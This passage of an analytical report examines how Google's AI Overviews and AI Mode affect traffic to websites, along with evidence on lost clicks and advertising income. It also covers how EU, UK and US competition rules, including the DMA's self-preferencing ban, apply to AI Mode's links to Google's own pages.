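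Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), compared English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in languages that the American launch of Overviews presumably didn't affect. Other researchers have cited the study as finding that traffic to the English articles fell by about 15%. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) cites a University of Washington paper for a fall of about 5% in visits from search, and notes that Google disputes the measure. The smaller figure may come from a later version of the same research. Both figures are much smaller than Agarwal and Sen's 38%, but Agarwal and Sen counted only searches that triggered an Overview, while the Wikipedia figures cover all the traffic to an article or all its visits from search.

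### How much money is at stake?

A lost visit costs a website money if the page would have earned something from it. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) loaded the pages that Overviews cited and found display advertising on at least 50.6% of them. Google's own sponsored results still appeared on results pages with Overviews, sometimes above the Overview.

Agarwal and Sen found that Overviews did not measurably change clicks on sponsored results. Together, the two studies suggest that publishers lose visits they could have earned money from while Google keeps its advertising clicks.

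Xu and colleagues don't give an amount. They measured which pages had ads and took their click figures from other research. Multiplying their 50.6% by Agarwal and Sen's lost clicks would be wrong, because those clicks would have gone to ordinary search results, where many of the sites cited in Overviews don't appear. A sound estimate would need the advertising income of the pages that people would have visited.

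### Google's claims about clicks

Google's *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* says that total unpaid clicks to websites have been "relatively stable year-over-year". Google published this soon after introducing AI Mode, so it doesn't cover 2026. Liz Reid, Google's head of Search, has also described clicks from AI Overviews as higher in quality, with more intent to buy and longer visits.

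The claim about the total doesn't contradict the experiments directly. Total clicks are the number of searches multiplied by the clicks per search, so more searching can make up for fewer clicks. In Agarwal and Sen's data, people made 0.64 outside clicks per search without Overviews and 0.52 with them. To keep the total unchanged, Google would need this much more searching:

0.64 ÷ 0.52 = 1.23, or 23% more searches

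Agarwal and Sen found no sign of an increase that large among people who saw Overviews. But their experiment lasted two weeks, and Google's argument is about habits that may take years to change. People may now ask Google questions they would never have typed into the old search box.

Total visits from Google can also stay stable while some kinds of site lose many, for example if publishers lose visits and shops or forums gain them. Xu and colleagues cite a survey by the trade group Digital Content Next, whose members reported a median fall of 10% in visits from Google Search over eight weeks in mid-2025.

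Agarwal and Sen tested the quality claim in a revision of their paper that PPC Land covered in June 2026. If Overviews mainly removed worthless visits, the extra visits that people made without them should have looked worse. The researchers found no meaningful difference between the groups in how often people pressed the back button, how often they left within ten seconds or how long they stayed. They conclude in ProMarket that AI answers can replace visits without measurably improving either the user's experience or the quality of the visits that remain. They didn't measure purchases, so Reid could still be right about intent to buy.

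Google has the records to answer most of these questions. When AI Mode launched in the US in May 2025, Digiday reported that Google wasn't sharing click-through data for it. Site owners can now see their own clicks in Search Console, but Google hasn't published the total number of clicks from AI Mode to other websites, the share of sessions that include such a click, or how often people who open a link to Google's search results then visit another site.

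Before Search Console showed these clicks, one site tried to estimate them by opting out of Google's AI features. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) reports the result and a possible rise in clicks on the site's regular listings. This 21% is unrelated to the 21% reported for Google's citations. The test shows that AI features can send a site a useful number of visitors, but not how many they take away, because Google still displays an AI answer after one site opts out and can build it from competitors' pages.

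### A test of the links themselves

To isolate the effect of links to Google, researchers would need to show people the same AI Mode answers and vary only the links. A browser extension like Agarwal and Sen's could do this. For an answer that mentions a film, it could assign people at random to one of three versions:

| What the reader sees | What the version would reveal |
|---|---|
| The film's title, linked to a Google search | Behaviour with AI Mode as it is |
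| The title as plain text | Whether the link raises or lowers visits to other sites |
| The title, linked to a review or the official site | How many visits a direct link in that position would send |

The researchers would also have to follow people beyond the first click, because a search-results page can lead to an outside site. Links back to Google could raise or lower the total number of visits to other websites. In the invented figures below, half of all Google searches lead to a visit, close to the 0.52 clicks per search that Agarwal and Sen observed on ordinary Google.

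| Per 1,000 answers | No search link | Link mostly prompts extra searches | Link mostly replaces direct visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits directly from the answer | 200 | 195 | 150 |
| New Google searches | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Visits from those searches | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| All visits to other sites | 250 | 270 | 225 |

In each of the last two columns, people make 50 extra searches. Other sites gain visits in the first of these columns because few of those people would otherwise have clicked an outside link, and lose visits in the second because all of them would have. Under these assumptions, the links reduce visits to other sites only if more than half of the extra searches replace a direct visit.

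The test would be feasible. If 30% of AI Mode searches lead to an outside click, detecting a change of two percentage points would take about 8,400 searches in each group by the usual statistical standards. The actual number would be higher because one person's searches resemble each other. Agarwal and Sen collected 12,507 AI Mode searches from a group that started with 295 people.

Neither they nor Wang and colleagues tested the effect of varying the links to Google, and nobody else appears to have published such a test. Google may have run one, since it has mentioned tests in which people found its search links helpful.

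Agarwal and Sen could partly answer this from their existing data, because their extension recorded every click in AI Mode. Their April comparison covers only clicks on outside sites, but a count of clicks on Google links would show the most visits those links could have diverted. One complication is that the extension sent people's Google searches to AI Mode, so someone who clicked a search-results link may have ended up back in AI Mode.

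### Which sites are most exposed?

The sites most likely to lose visits to AI answers don't always cover the subjects with the most links to Google. In Agarwal and Sen's revised results, Overviews clearly reduced clicks on searches for information. For searches meant to complete a transaction or find a particular website, the effect was too small or too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A finance publisher that explains how pensions work may therefore lose many visits even though google.com has only a small share of Finance citations.

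Travel publishers face both risks. Google receives more than half of the citations in that niche, and an AI answer can summarise much of what a travel blog offers. Xu and colleagues cite the case of The Planet D, a travel blog that shut down after its traffic fell by 90%. It began losing visitors after Google introduced Overviews, well before AI Mode existed, so the recent links to Google can't have started the decline.

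Unlike a blog, a hotel or plumber can lose a website visit and still make a sale, for example when a customer reads the opening hours on its Business Profile and then calls. A directory that earns money by introducing customers to plumbers gets nothing when it loses the visit. The same is true of booking and review sites, which offer many of the details that Google displays on its own cards.

How much a retailer loses depends largely on where the sale takes place. Growth Memo found that people used AI Mode's product previews like small product pages. A shop that makes the sale still earns money from a customer who never opens its website, but it has fewer chances to show that customer its other products. A review site that earns commission when readers follow its links to a shop earns no commission from people who never visit the review site.

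Small publishers may have lost the largest share of their search traffic. Briefly's *Google's AI Referalls Tank, Sending Far Less Traffic to Online Publishers* reports year-on-year falls of about 60% for small publishers, 47% for medium-sized ones and 22% for large ones. These figures include losses from every cause, such as changes in Google's rankings and readers' loss of interest.

### Does SE Ranking's advice follow from its data?

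Deda gives site owners three recommendations. The best supported is to maintain their Business Profiles, because AI Mode often links to them. This mainly helps businesses with local customers and offers little to an online magazine. Deda adds that complete information and good reviews make a citation more likely, which is plausible, but the study didn't compare complete profiles with incomplete ones.

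The report also recommends finding out which sites AI Mode cites most in a given field and building a presence there. Identifying those sites is justified because they differ between niches, so a recruiter and a hotel need to watch different ones. Building a presence on them assumes that a company on a frequently cited platform will benefit from the platform's citations. To show that, SE Ranking would need to follow companies before and after they joined such platforms.

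Deda's broadest recommendation is to invest in being mentioned in AI answers even when the mentions bring no traffic, because, Deda argues, direct links are losing value. SE Ranking's data can't support this, because the study counted links but didn't measure unlinked mentions or sales. The average answer also appears to have more links to outside sites than before.

Citation Labs' findings give the recommendation some independent support, since people often accepted AI Mode's shortlist and didn't consider brands missing from it. But they also often passed over unfamiliar brands on it, so a mention alone may do little for a new company.

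Deda suggests using SE Ranking's AI Mode Tracker to find the most-cited sites and follow mentions of a brand. A company that mainly wants to know whether AI Mode sends it visitors can check Search Console instead.

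## Does competition law restrict Google from favouring its own pages here?

In the European Union, Google may not rank its own services more favourably than similar services from other companies. The European Commission, which enforces that rule, fined Google €460 million in July 2026 for breaking it in ordinary search results. The Commission hasn't decided how the rule applies to AI Mode. Britain has adopted a similar rule that explicitly covers AI Mode and takes effect on 17 December 2026. The United States has no equivalent rule.

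Most legal complaints about Google's AI answers concern its use of publishers' articles to generate those answers. A publisher could win such a case without changing how AI Mode links to google.com. Most of the increase in Google citations that SE Ranking reported comes from links that open another Google search, and these are the hardest to challenge even under the rules on self-preferencing.

### The Google Shopping case

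Self-preferencing means that a dominant platform treats its own services better than its rivals'. The leading European case concerned Google's comparison-shopping service, which lists prices from different shops. Google placed results from this service in a box at or near the top of its search page, with pictures and prices. Rival comparison sites could appear only as ordinary links, and Google's ranking algorithms tended to push them down, but Google didn't apply those algorithms to its own service. The European Commission found that even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, on the fourth page of results, and in June 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion.

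The Commission used Article 102 of the EU's main treaty, which forbids companies to abuse a dominant position. It had to show that Google dominated general search, and that its conduct departed from normal competition and could harm competition. Its evidence included traffic records and results from about 1.7 billion searches. Some rival sites suddenly lost 85% of their traffic from Google in the UK and up to 92% in Germany after Google demoted them.

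The EU's General Court upheld the fine in November 2021, although it rejected the finding that Google had also harmed competition in general search. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal in September 2024. Its judges said that a dominant company doesn't break the law merely by favouring its own products, but in this case rivals depended on Google for a large share of their visitors and couldn't easily replace them, and users concentrated on the first few results. The Commission had to prove that harm was possible, but not that it had happened.

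A similar case about AI Mode would need evidence that its links to Google can take important traffic from competitors. No one has published a measurement of this, so a regulator would have to collect most of the evidence itself.

### A rule that doesn't require proof of harm

The EU's Digital Markets Act, adopted in 2022, sets rules in advance for the largest platforms, or "gatekeepers". Article 6(5), quoted in full in Near Media's *Why Google’s typical local search results do not comply with DMA*, bars a gatekeeper from treating its own services "more favourably, in ranking" than similar services from others. It also requires the conditions for ranking to be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory.

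Google has had to follow this rule since 7 March 2024. The European Commission listed Search, Maps, Shopping and YouTube as separate Google services in 2023, according to *Case DMA.100193* (2026), its full decision on Google Search. That makes it harder for Google to argue that Maps and Shopping are just parts of its search engine.

PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* describes the test that the Commission applied. A breach has three elements:

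1. Google shows a service that is distinct from Google Search on its results page or alongside the results.
2. Other companies offer similar services that Google also ranks there.
3. Google treats its own service more favourably.

The Commission judges whether a service is distinct from search by what users can do with it. If they can filter and compare competing offers on the results page before buying or booking, Google is providing more than search. A service can also be distinct because Google builds it from a selected pool of data instead of searching the whole web. The Commission applied that reasoning to sports results, which come mostly from licensed data.

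The Commission decides whether services are similar by comparing their tasks and functions, without defining a market as it would in a traditional competition case. The services don't have to be perfect substitutes. The Commission also interprets "ranking" broadly to include how often a service appears, how much information it shows, whether it has pictures and what users can do with it.

Under this test, the Commission found that Google had favoured nine of its services: products, flights, trains, lodging, local places, Google Maps, translation, sports information and games. It didn't have to show that competitors had lost visitors or money. Alphabet, Google's parent company, objected that there was no evidence of harm, but the Commission replied that the rule applies regardless of effects on a particular market. This is the biggest difference from Google Shopping, and it makes the lack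 of click data for AI Mode much less of an obstacle.

### Where the European cases stand

The European Commission announced the July decision in *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The €890 million total includes €430 million for a separate breach in Google's app store. Google had 60 days to treat other companies' services fairly in its results or risk further penalties. It can comply by giving rivals equal prominence or by no longer giving its own services special prominence.

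The Commission acknowledged that Google had begun testing new displays for shopping, hotels and flights, and called them substantial progress. Google also submitted proposals for applying the decision to AI Overviews and AI Mode. Discussions of those proposals were to continue, with no announced deadline. The Initiative for Neutral Search wants the ban on self-preferencing to cover both AI features, according to Tech Policy Press' *The high stakes behind the EU's €890M Google DMA fine*.

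Google said in July that it was considering an appeal against the self-preferencing fine, but there appears to be no public report that it has filed one. In September, Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reported an appeal against a different order, which requires Google to share search data with competitors.

The EU's other main case concerns Google's use of publishers' articles and YouTube videos for AI. The European Commission announced the antitrust inquiry in December 2025 in *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*. The Commission is examining whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and YouTube creators and gives itself access to material that rival AI developers can't get. The inquiry, case AT.40983, has no legal deadline, according to European Interest's *Commission investigates Google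 for possible anticompetitive conduct in online content use*.

The inquiry was still open in September 2026. The Express Tribune's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a questionnaire in which the Commission asked publishers whether they would use Google's proposed way to withhold their content from AI search without losing their place in ordinary results. The Commission also asked what they thought of Google's decision to combine AI Overviews and AI Mode. Publishers could therefore mention Google's links to its own pages in their answers, but the inquiry isn't about those links.

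The European Publishers Council, a trade group, filed its own complaint in February 2026. When the inquiry opened, the group said that Google offered publishers neither a meaningful choice nor fair payment (Creatives Unite, *Commission to investigate Google's AI practices*). Five French organisations followed in October with a complaint about AI Overviews and AI Mode, objecting to lost visits and to their lack of control over how Google uses their content (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). A French press association had already asked France's competition authority in August to make Google pay for AI Overviews (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*).

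These complaints could bring publishers money or more control over their articles. They don't address whether a hotel's name should link to Google's own card or to a booking site.

### Britain's new rules

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, has imposed separate requirements on ranking and on publishers' content. The ranking requirement is more relevant to SE Ranking's finding.

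The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, issued on 17 June 2026, requires Google to apply the same objective criteria to its own services and equivalent services from others. It names AI Mode as one of the features covered. Google may depart from this requirement while it tests a new feature, but normally for no more than six months and only as far as the test requires.

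According to the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement*, the rule covers the position of features such as maps and links to Google's specialised services relative to unpaid results, but not the design of those features. Google can therefore keep a flights box that contains only its own data, but has to use fair criteria to decide where the box appears.

If AI Mode put a Google hotel card above a link to Tripadvisor, the CMA could ask whether Google judged the two by relevance and quality or gave its own card an automatic advantage. It couldn't use this rule to make Google include Tripadvisor's reviews in the card. The EU decision goes further, because the Commission also compares the pictures, prices and buttons each service receives.

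The publisher requirement dates from 3 June. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) describes its main purpose as giving publishers control over the use of their content in AI. But Google must also take reasonable steps to credit that content clearly and give users a way to reach it. If an answer relies on an article but links the relevant words to a Google search, the publisher could complain about poor attribution even if it couldn't show that the link was illegal self-preferencing.

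The CMA has postponed a decision on payment for publishers. In January, its *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026) said the regulator would watch the effect of its first measures for 12 months before deciding whether publishers need further help to get fair terms.

### American cases

In the main US search case, a federal court in Washington ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, largely through paid contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. The final judgment on remedies, from December 2025, restricts those contracts and requires Google to share some data with competitors. It doesn't regulate how Google ranks links to its own pages. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

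A group of states argued in that case that Google harmed competition through self-preferencing, by making specialised sites such as Yelp less visible. The judge rejected that claim in 2023, before the trial, for lack of evidence. Yelp filed its own lawsuit in August 2024, accusing Google of using its power in general search to favour its local results. That lawsuit is relevant to Business Profiles, although it predates AI Mode.

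The publisher lawsuits concern Google's use of websites' content in AI Overviews. The education company Chegg sued in February 2025, and Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued that September. Both argue that websites can't refuse to supply material for the overviews without risking their place in search, and that the overviews replace visits to their pages. If they win, Google might have to pay for content or let sites withhold it, but neither outcome would directly limit its links to google.com.

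| Proceeding | Latest stage | Does it concern links to Google's own pages? |
|---|---|---|
| EU case on Google Search | Breach found in July 2026; talks on AI features to continue | Yes, but the decision doesn't cover AI Mode |
| EU antitrust inquiry into AI content | Open since December 2025 | No, it concerns publishers' and creators' content |
| European Publishers Council complaint | Filed in February 2026 | No, it concerns content and lost traffic |
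| French publishers' complaints | Filed in August and October 2026 | No, they concern content, payment and lost visits |
| UK fair ranking requirement | Takes effect on 17 December 2026 | Yes, including in AI Mode |
| UK publisher requirement | Imposed on 3 June 2026 | Only indirectly, through attribution |
| US search case | Remedies judgment in December 2025, then appeals | No |
| Yelp's US lawsuit | Filed in August 2024 | Yes, in local search |
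| Chegg's and Penske Media's US lawsuits | Filed in 2025 | No, they concern content and lost visits |

### How the rules apply to AI Mode's links

No regulator has ruled on the links in SE Ranking's data, but the Commission's July decision gives a reasonable idea of which ones Google would find hardest to defend.

A link from AI Mode to a Google results page doesn't obviously promote a distinct service, because Google presents AI Mode as part of Search. The website that might have received the link is also unlikely to compete with Google Search. If a film's title opens a Google search instead of a review, for example, the review site loses a possible visit, but it doesn't run a search engine. Bing does compete with Google Search, but few people would expect Google to divide these links between itself and Bing.

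The results page may still contain a shopping or hotel unit that breaks the rule. The July decision already covers that unit, which would break the rule even if the user had typed the search themselves.

A regulator could instead treat AI Mode as a distinct service that Google promotes ahead of ChatGPT and other answer tools. That would challenge AI Mode's place in Search rather than the links in its answers. The law on this is unsettled. PPC Land describes a ruling on AI Overviews in which a Frankfurt court interpreted the idea of a separate product narrowly but did not decide whether such summaries count as search results.

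**Business Profiles** are more exposed, but much depends on how AI Mode displays them. A card with one plumber's phone number and hours doesn't let anyone compare plumbers, but five cards with a map, ratings, filters and booking buttons would resemble the local and lodging units in the July decision.

The Commission also objected to buttons that open Google Maps from a page about a local business, because competing services had no comparable link to their own maps. AI Mode could raise the same problem when it opens a Business Profile. Google has long resisted this approach. According to Near Media's *Google Attempts to Redefine Its Local Services to Avoid DMA Compliance Consequences*, Google seems to define Business Profiles as part of its core search service, despite their close connection to Maps.

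The strength of a complaint under Article 6(5) also depends on which site is displaced. Yelp and Tripadvisor help people choose among businesses, so they can plausibly claim to offer a service similar to Google's. A plumber can't make that claim for their own website, so they may have a weaker complaint than Yelp even if they lose more visits when AI Mode links to a Google profile.

**Product panels** are the easiest to challenge because both the 2017 and the 2026 decisions centred on comparison shopping. A panel that lists prices from several sellers does much the same job as a comparison site such as the German company Idealo. A regulator would need to check whether AI Mode gives Idealo an equally prominent place.

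Under the July decision, Google would have a weak defence in arguing that competing comparison services can supply some of the offers in its product displays if those services must become Google's partners to be seen. The Commission's view is that such a condition, unless Google can justify it, turns rivals into suppliers to Google's own service.

| Link | Is it a distinct service? | Who offers something similar? | Strength of a case under Article 6(5) |
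|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | Probably not | Other search engines | Weak |
| Business Profile | Perhaps, if users can compare or book | Yelp, Tripadvisor and other directories | Moderate |
| Product panel | Probably, if it compares sellers | Comparison-shopping sites | Strong, if rivals get less prominence |

Links to Google Flights also fit the July decision well, since flights were one of the nine services, but SE Ranking found very few of these links in February. The legal case is weakest against links to Google's search results, which make up the largest part of the self-citation figure.

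YouTube is a separate service in the Commission's 2023 list and competes with other video sites, so its links meet the first two parts of the test more easily than links to search results do. But YouTube isn't one of the nine services in the July decision, and a regulator would have to show that Google favours it over similar video services.

### Google's defence

In its response to the CMA's proposals, Google (2026) said that it ranks results by relevance and quality and gives its own products no special treatment. Its argument in the EU case was more detailed, and parts of it are persuasive.

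Alphabet pointed out that the Digital Markets Act allows search results to take any form, including direct answers. Search engines have also long used licensed data and information supplied by businesses, because web pages can be incomplete or out of date. Alphabet added that a service should count as separate only if evidence shows that people use it for a different purpose.

The Commission agreed that results can take any form, but said a unit's functions decide whether it is still part of a search engine. This test works well for a box in which users compare hotels, choose dates and start a booking, but is less convincing for a card with an address and phone number. If every answer built from licensed data counted as a separate service, Google could face objections to showing simple facts that most people expect from a search engine.

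Google also says it has tried to comply, and PPC Land reports that it claims to have proposed more than 40 solutions for Article 6(5) alone. But the Commission found that the measures in force had not changed since March 2024, and proposals or tests don't end a breach. The fine suggests some restraint, since it was about 0.13% of Alphabet's annual turnover and the law allowed up to 10%. The Commission took into account that this was one of its first decisions under the Act.

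### How a regulator could use a citation count

The number of links to google.com is relevant because the Commission's definition of ranking includes frequency. A count can show that Google's cards have become more common and help a regulator choose where to look. On SE Ranking's figures, Travel would be a better starting point than Finance.

A citation count can't establish a breach of competition law on its own. If AI Mode answers 100 questions about hotels and links to Google's hotel cards in 80 answers and a competitor's in 20, Google may have won those 80 places under fair criteria. If the counts were 50 each, Google could still be breaking the law by giving only its own cards photos, prices and a booking button.

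The total also combines links that the law treats differently. A regulator would need to separate product panels from help pages and searches, then compare each Google service with similar services from other companies. It would also need answers shown to users in its own jurisdiction, and neither SE Ranking study is known to include answers from Europe.

Regulators can get better evidence than any tracking company. The Commission sent Google four formal requests for information in the Search case, and the CMA can require compliance reports. With Google's ranking criteria and internal tests, regulators could check whether Google ranked a link to google.com against other links or reserved a place for it in the answer.
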